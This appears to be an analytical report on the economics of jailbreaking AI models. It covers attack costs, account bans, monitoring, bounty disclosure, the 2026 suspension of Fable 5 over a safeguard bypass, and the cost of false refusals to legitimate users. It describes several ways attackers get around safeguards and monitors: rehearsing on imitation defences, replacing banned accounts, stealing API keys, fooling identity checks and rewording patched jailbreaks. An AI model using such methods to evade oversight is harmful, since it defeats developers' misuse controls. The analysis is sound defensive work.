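Halving the price of a prompt would save the attacker less than $4, while a developer that makes accounts harder to get can add thousands of dollars to the attack cost. Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) has almost the same effect on that cost as doubling the chance that it is caught (b), so a developer that can't make its model harder to jailbreak can still raise the cost by detecting more attempts.

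An attacker can make fewer attempts under observation by practising on an imitation of the developer's defences, built from open-weight models, and using only his best jailbreaks on the real system. If practice raised his success rate from 1.4% to 20%, he would need only 1.2 accounts on average at a 5% ban rate.

### How attackers replace accounts

Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans in that period. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company can also ban a user's other accounts, and it tries to detect and stop new ones.

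These counts don't show how many of the banned people came back. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of them wanted help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. He also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

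Companies that train their own models on Claude's answers replace accounts on a much larger scale. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about 55 requests per account. Most of these were ordinary questions from Moonshot's own customers, so a monitor looking for weapons requests would have found nothing in them. These cases are therefore weak evidence about b, but they suggest that a well-organised buyer can get accounts cheaply and in bulk.

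Some attackers avoid paying for an account by stealing API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use a model. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks. A lone hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the rightful owners. If the developer cancels a stolen key, the thief needs another, and the victim has to repair the damage.

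### Making accounts harder to replace

An identity check raises the price of an account and can deter people who don't want to give their names. Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans the account if the user doesn't provide it.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much time such checks add. The main red team keeps its accounts, but each time a tester would have lost one, the developer tells him and adds the time needed to replace it to his score. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check and open a new account. Experts then adjust that time for illegal methods that the testers can't try. If replacing an account takes 10 hours, the 3.5 bans in the example above would add 35 hours. If attackers are as patient as the worked example of the uplift model assumes,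 that would prevent about 8% of successes.

That figure could be far too high for an attacker willing to use illegal methods. One Russian-speaking criminal used software to open accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces and to complete their identity checks. He also sent victims to lookalike websites, where they completed a genuine identity check while he captured the verified session. He used these methods against other kinds of company, but an AI developer that relies on similar checks would have the same weakness.

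Keeping records of what users send raises b. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. If a filter judges each prompt separately and has a 0.1% chance of recognising it as part of an attack, it has an 18% chance of recognising at least one of 200 variations. A system that can compare the prompts may spot the repetition long before the 200th. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable 5 and similarly capable models. Most consumer data was already retained, so the change affected organisations whose contracts had let them use Claude without retention.

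A filter strict enough to stop a poisoner would also stop a toxicologist. If the developer serves verified professionals through a separate programme, it can apply stricter filters to everyone else. Anthropic offers its Mythos models, which have fewer safeguards than Fable, only to approved partners. After investigating several biological cases, it concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. But an impostor or thief who got into one would gain abilities that the public models block. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model through other companies, and all of them failed.

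### When one detection is enough

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* argues that catching misusers can partly substitute for making models robust. The essay was written in the time of Claude 2 and GPT-4 and assumes that future models will be no harder to jailbreak than those were. For biology, it proposes leaving dangerous subjects out of the main model's training data and offering them only through a separate, more expensive service. Users of that service would have to show something like a passport. Several different AI monitors would check the questions and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. If they found evidence of bioterrorism, the developer would permanently ban the user and report them to the FBI.

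Monitoring can work even if it misses most dangerous questions. Suppose the experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of questions, and each of a competent attacker's questions has a 5% chance of being among them. If he needs 100 answers, the chance that the experts see at least one of his questions is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

That figure depends on how many answers the attacker needs and on whether the first detection stops him. In the table, each question has a 5% chance of detection. The last column is for an attacker who can always open another account.

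| Answers needed | Chance of at least one detection | Average bans if he keeps coming back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

So the same monitoring can stop almost everyone who needs 100 answers if a ban keeps them out, or cost each of them the price of five accounts if they can open new ones. The virology platform's operator could clearly replace banned accounts. Arrest would stop an attacker, but police don't catch everyone a developer reports. If one detection in ten led to an arrest, 39% of attackers who needed 100 answers would be arrested before they finished.

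The calculation also treats detections as independent. If 10% of attackers had a method that none of the monitors could see, the developer would catch at most 90% of attackers, however many questions they asked. The essay proposes using several kinds of monitor and banning people for attempting a jailbreak, so that nobody has time to learn what gets past all of them. The developer would test this by having a red team of biologists and AI experts try to get answers to, say, 50 varied questions without a very high chance of being caught.

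Even with a 99.4% detection rate, an average of 1.2 out of 200 attackers would finish undetected. The essay therefore proposes that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the developer's models, the developer should either close the service or spend much more on detection.

All this assumes that a would-be bioterrorist needs hundreds of answers. The essay concedes that the plan would be in trouble if one to 30 very good answers were enough, but considers it unlikely that so few would help much. A reply in the comments warns that with models that surpass human experts, a handful of answers might be enough, and states that can already hire human experts would have a new reason to attack. The essay sets a looser standard for cybercrime, because a single hacking question does much less damage. If each criminal request does $1,000 of damage, holding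 the total below 100,000 requests might be enough to keep losses under $100 million.

### How long a jailbreak lasts

Once a developer fixes the weakness behind a jailbreak, the jailbreak is worthless, so only the people who used it before the fix can share the cost of finding it. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $50,000 to find, and two new attackers buy it each day, with all buyers splitting the cost equally. If it lasts 30 days, 60 people pay about $830 each. If it lasts one day, two people pay $25,000 each, which is most of what a novice has. If the finder posts it online for free, everyone else can use it for free until the developer fixes the weakness.

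Patching a jailbreak also interrupts attackers partway through a project. In Clymer and colleagues' example, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, because he has to act on them before he knows what to ask next. At that rate, he needs 34 days to get 100 answers. He needs two jailbreaks if each lasts 30 days, but could need 34 if the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours, as in the example. If each jailbreak takes seven hours of expert work, the total rises from 14 hours to 238.

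The larger number is realistic only if each new jailbreak takes as much work as the last, but an attacker might just reword the old one. Clymer and colleagues would test for this by making many variations of any jailbreak the red team finds, giving these to different testers, and seeing how well the updated safeguards hold up.

The developer has to find out about a jailbreak before patching it, from its own monitors, the internet or someone who reports it. A public jailbreak is free to use but may therefore not last long, while one that a careful attacker keeps private is expensive but may last for months.

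One repair in 2026 took no more than 18 days. On 12 June the US government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way round its safeguards, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic had judged the original weakness minor because other public models could find the same software flaws, so the response was unusually urgent for a modest problem. If an attacker could retry freely and his attempts were independent, he would get past a 99% block after about 100 attempts, so the developer would depend on noticing the failed ones.

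### Who reports jailbreaks

A bounty brings in reports of jailbreaks that a developer's own monitoring would miss, and it gives the finder an alternative to selling to criminals. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how poorly this works. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, both companies require researchers to apply and to sign an agreement not to publish their findings without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement, but it doesn't pay.

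In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Secrecy agreements can also keep a jailbreak usable for longer when it works on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a researcher who reports such a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn the others, so attackers could keep using it elsewhere after the first company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify every affected company at once and publish how long each takes to fix its model.

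### The one-month rule

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives the developer one month to improve its safeguards or restrict access to the model if its estimate shows risk heading above the acceptable threshold. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary and tested it with a simulation. Simulated novices start their projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected model.

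The risk rises gradually after the jailbreak appears, because even with full access a novice needs weeks or months to finish. In the published run, the risk crossed the threshold after three months, so a one-month deadline left two months to spare. But the deadline starts when the developer notices the danger. If the developer learned of a private jailbreak after ten weeks and took a full month to respond, the response would finish in the fifteenth week, about a week or two too late.

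The three-month figure also comes from example settings, so it could be very different for another model or another kind of weapon. Like the uplift model, the simulation assumes that a public jailbreak attracts no extra attackers. If it did, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

### Harmless-looking requests and private customers

Monitoring works badly when no single request looks dangerous. Anthropic found an account that used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. It asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which any purchasing clerk might need. In biology, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's biological filters let most of that work through because they were designed to keep novices from making known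 weapons. Anthropic banned the account for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Part of the difficulty is that a monitor can't flag harmful intent when even an investigator can't establish it, and Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant any harm.

Privacy limits how much a developer can monitor. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company keep their data. The consultancy Forrester also raised the concern, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, that data kept for safety might become visible to the government.

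Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a compromise that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated systems will still look for misuse across many sessions, but the warnings will go to the customer's own staff, with no need for human review at Anthropic. This should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's key, since the bank wants to catch him. It would not help if the customer itself were misusing the model, so the developer has to choose its customers carefully. The virology platform had used a service that kept no data, which hid its users' questions.

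## Raising the cost or aiming for near-zero success

A developer that relies on monitoring, bans and quick repairs assumes that some attacks will get through. It could instead try to make almost every attack fail, whatever the attacker spends. The choice affects how it tests its safeguards, how many harmless requests it blocks, and what it does when somebody reports a jailbreak.

### The reasons for each goal

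Ehghaghi and colleagues want an attack cost "high enough to deter realistic threat actors", not perfect robustness, because real attackers have limited budgets.

Anthropic gives a slightly different reason for raising the cost of attacks in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its launch announcement of June 2026. The company thinks it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, but it wants any that remain to be slow and costly enough for it to detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues rely on the cost itself to deter attackers, whereas Anthropic mainly wants time to respond, so the added cost helps only if the company is monitoring for jailbreaks.

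A developer with a near-zero target would instead limit how often its model answers harmful requests, such as to one in 1,000, and not release the model until it met that limit. The main argument for such a target is that a single success may be catastrophic. Suppose 100 groups each plan to release a pathogen that would kill a million people, and a group that gets the model's help has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the safeguards stop 99 of the groups, the expected death toll from the remaining one is still 10,000. If the 100 groups were instead planning frauds of $100,000 each, stopping 99 of them would limit losses to $100,000, and few people would want stronger safeguards.

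Another argument is that some attackers can pay almost any price. Anthropic gave both arguments for launching Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it wrote that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic" and cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. For hacking, in the same product, it aimed to make jailbreaks expensive. A broad filter doesn't guarantee near-zero success, because an attacker can still try to trick it, but it does make it harder to pass off a weapons question as ordinary research.

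### From a break rate to a price

If each try costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average to succeed and spends c/p. Cost-imposition aims to raise c/p, and a near-zero target aims to lower p, which also raises c/p. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this to Gray Swan's rates for models released in November 2026, and to GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's public contest that month. The last column assumes each try costs 10 cents.

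| Model and test | Breaks per attempt | Average tries for a break | Tries for a 95% chance | Cost of a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 16 | 47 | $5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 18 | 52 | $5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 34 | 102 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 71 | 213 | $21 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, contest | 0.3% | 333 | 998 | $100 |

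If a model blocks 98.6% of attempts and each attempt costs $0.10, an attacker could be almost certain of a break for $21. Raising the average cost of a break to $30,000, a novice's whole budget, would require a success rate of 1 in 300,000 attempts. Even then, a novice who spent all of it would have a 63% chance of success. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a success rate of about 1 in 5.8 million.

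Such a rate would be hard to verify. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 900,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 300,000. Gray Swan's November contest drew 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, or about 220,000 per model. Even if every attempt on a model had failed, testers could have been 95% confident only that its rate was below about 1 in 73,000.

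A low success rate therefore protects people only if tries are expensive, limited or likely to be noticed. If each try took an hour of skilled work at $100, a break on GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry would cost $7,100 on average instead of $7. If an attacker could make only ten tries, he would have a 13% chance of a break. But among 1,000 such attackers, about 130 would succeed, and any of them could post the jailbreak. If a failed try led to arrest instead of a ban, he couldn't try again with a new account.

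The contest results show that the attempts aren't really independent. The 4,508 entrants averaged about 1,260 attempts each, and 2.8% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, about half of the people who made just 25 attempts would have broken a model. But about three quarters of the entrants never broke one, while the rest averaged 133 breaks each. Even allowing for people who gave up early, skill must have varied a great deal.

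When attackers differ in skill, an average success rate like 1.4% overstates the danger from novices and understates the danger from experts. Suppose a quarter of attackers succeed on 5.6% of tries and the rest never succeed. The overall rate is still 1.4%, but the skilled quarter need only about 18 tries each on average. After 213 tries each, 25% of the attackers would have a break, compared with 95% if every attacker had the same 1.4% success rate.

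Measured success rates also depend on the attacks used, as do measured costs. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and others (2025), who designed attacks specifically against 12 recent defences. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though the original reports had given success rates close to zero. A developer that met a near-zero target against a fixed list of attacks might miss it by a wide margin against an attacker who had studied its defence.

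### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed over what to do about a real but narrow jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for approved partners. Fable 5's filters send requests that appear to involve hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Before the launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours on a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, people like them would need at least 333 hours on average to find one. The AI Security Institute's specialists got further in much less time. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Davies as saying that his team needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes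 worked for several steps of a hacking task. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower bypass. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to say that the models could be jailbroken.

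The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

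*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026) reports that he gave no basis for thinking the restrictions necessary. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. Kessler declined to say whether Jassy had raised concerns first (S&P Global, 2026).

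David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest public explanation. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the bypass defeated the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem.

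Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos. The White House said that Anthropic had earlier given access to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic said the company had since revoked it. The order is therefore not a clear example of a government enforcing a near-zero target, and no official published a limit on how often a model may fail. But the demand to repair or withdraw a model over one narrow bypass comes close to such a target in practice.

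Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The suspension lasted 18 days. If researchers reported one narrow bypass a month and each led to a suspension that long, a model would be offline about 60% of the time. The standard would be much less severe if developers could repair each bypass within a day and the government accepted the repairs quickly.

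Anthropic then tested whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, and reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

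These tests are good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but they don't fully address Sacks's worry that attackers could reach the abilities only Mythos has. An official told Axios that the administration treated Anthropic's models differently because other models did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. That would justify a stricter standard for Fable 5 only if bypassing the safeguards on its less dangerous abilities makes it likely that someone can bypass those on the dangerous ones.

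A narrow bypass is little evidence that a model's safeguards are weak. Anthropic believes that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. If so, testers would find one even in a model with strong safeguards. The breadth of a bypass and the hours it took to find are much better evidence. By that measure, the few hours that the AI Security Institute needed were a better reason for concern than Amazon's report.

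In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked what standard the government had used. They wanted to know whether the capability was unique to one model and whether the department had evaluated all models, including open-weight ones, in the same way. Their questions amount to asking how hard it would be to get the same capability another way.

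The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and more than 100 American institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials.

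The main visible change was the new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The failure of the old safeguards had set off the suspension, but Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI when members of Congress asked who assesses such risks.

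### Few requests or many, one attacker or thousands

Whether to raise the cost of attacks or aim for near-zero success depends on how many answers an attacker needs to cause a given kind of harm. Suppose a model answers one harmful request in 1,000, each try costs 10 cents and takes a minute, and no jailbreak can be reused. An attacker who needs three answers would make about 3,000 tries, which would take 50 hours and cost $300. One who needs 100 answers would make about 100,000 tries, which would take about 1,670 hours and cost $10,000, and any reasonably careful developer would notice him. The same success rate is therefore a serious obstacle to a long weapons project but a minor one to a short plan.

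A long project may require many narrow jailbreaks, but a single universal jailbreak can serve for all of it. A developer that worries about long projects should therefore concentrate on making universal jailbreaks hard to develop, as Anthropic tries to, and can tolerate some narrow ones. For short plans, narrow jailbreaks matter just as much as universal ones.

The strongest reason to aim for near-zero success is that safeguards cannot be repaired in time to stop a fast attack, so they have to work the first time. But a determined attacker can make many tries in a day, so even a very low success rate may not be enough. For abilities that enable fast attacks, the separate programmes for verified professionals described in the previous section are safer.

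The number of attackers also matters. If safeguards stop half of a thousand fraudsters, they prevent about half the damage, so they don't need to stop them all. The average attacker's success rate is a poor guide to the risk from a single state programme, because the state can hire the people most likely to succeed.

| Kind of harm | Raising the attack cost | Near-zero success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
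| A novice's weapons project that needs hundreds of answers over months | Works well if no cheap universal jailbreak exists | Works well if the developer notices repeated tries |
| A short plan that needs a few answers | Adds hours or a few hundred dollars | Works only if tries are limited |
| Fraud or hacking by thousands of people | Works if the cost exceeds the profit and nobody shares the jailbreak | Goes further than necessary |
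| A state programme | Rarely exceeds the budget | Helps only if the state's experts fail too |

### What blocking costs legitimate users

Anthropic's filters deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, to raise the attack cost. Suppose a filter scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests scoring 80 or more could do real harm. An attacker knows a trick that lowers any score by 20 points. If the filter blocks scores of 80 and above, a request that would normally score 85 gets through because it now scores 65. If the filter blocks scores of 50 and above, it still stops that request, and the trick only works for requests that would normally score between 50 and 70. But the filter then also blocks honest requests that score between 50 and 80.

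Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It considers the reported bypasses, including Amazon's, to have entered the margin without reaching the dangerous requests beyond it. On that view, the safeguards worked as designed even though the attacks succeeded. An attack success rate would count successes inside and beyond the margin equally, so a near-zero target might penalize a developer for having a wide margin.

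At launch, the filters diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to the weaker model. Suppose people start 100 million sessions a week, the filters divert 5% of them, nine in ten diversions are mistakes, and each mistake costs the user $1 in time or quality. These mistakes would cost users about $234 million a year. A biology filter would be worth that if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 1 in 4,300. A fraud filter would have to prevent 234,000 frauds of $1,000 each per year. So a developer can reasonably accept far more mistaken diversions in biology than in fraud.

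The burden on some users is much heavier than this average. Most users hardly notice the biology filter, but Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't use it for much of their work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter might mistake this kind of research for weapons work. Delaying a new medicine could lead to deaths, though nobody can say how many.

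False refusals can also weaken defences. Moussouris argued that defenders will fall behind unless AI models help them find flaws the way Amazon's researchers had. The June repair temporarily made this problem worse by adding false alarms. Users had already complained about excessive blocking at the first launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

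Improving a filter can reduce false refusals with less loss of protection than narrowing its margin. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology filter learns from, listed harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, diversions fell by about 85%, and the filter still generally caught harmful requests and research with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic hasn't said whether the new version is easier to jailbreak. If it isn't, most of the earlier false refusals added very little safety in the long run, though they let the company release the model weeks or months sooner.

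### Whether robustness is worth its price yet

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether companies should spend much on jailbreak robustness at today's level of risk. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, was unsure whether the company's earlier effort had been worthwhile. One reason for doubt is that blocking a jailbreak saves no one if the jailbreak wouldn't have helped the attacker, and the Boston trial found no clear uplift from mid-2025 models.

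Some sceptics accept that strong safeguards would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, especially if vetted researchers could still use the unprotected model. They object that the same staff could reduce larger risks, such as future AI systems escaping human control. Suppose a team's work on jailbreaks would prevent a tenth of $30 billion in expected yearly harm, which is worth $3 billion a year. If the same team could instead cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, that would be worth $10 billion. Both estimates are guesses, and the comparison also depends on whether people who build filters would be good at the other work.

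Building safeguards can take staff away from other work. Anthropic moved people from several teams to double the number working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch. Safeguards can also get in the way of safety research. For example, developers can block some jailbreaks by no longer letting users write the opening words of the model's answer, but outside researchers use that feature to study how models behave.

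The other side starts from the principle, applied to most industries, that a company should be able to cover the damage it causes, for example by buying insurance. By that standard, a company whose product adds billions of dollars in expected harm each year can't excuse itself by pointing to a larger danger elsewhere. Sceptics reply that companies won't apply this standard to the largest risks, since meeting it might require them to stop developing AI. That may be true, but failing to apply the standard to the largest risks doesn't justify ignoring the smaller ones.

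Newer models have weakened the sceptics' argument that AI gives attackers little extra help. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its own assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere. No outside trial has confirmed this, and the company has an interest in justifying the restrictions that annoyed its customers. But robust safeguards take time to build, and a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would have to build them after the model was already in use.
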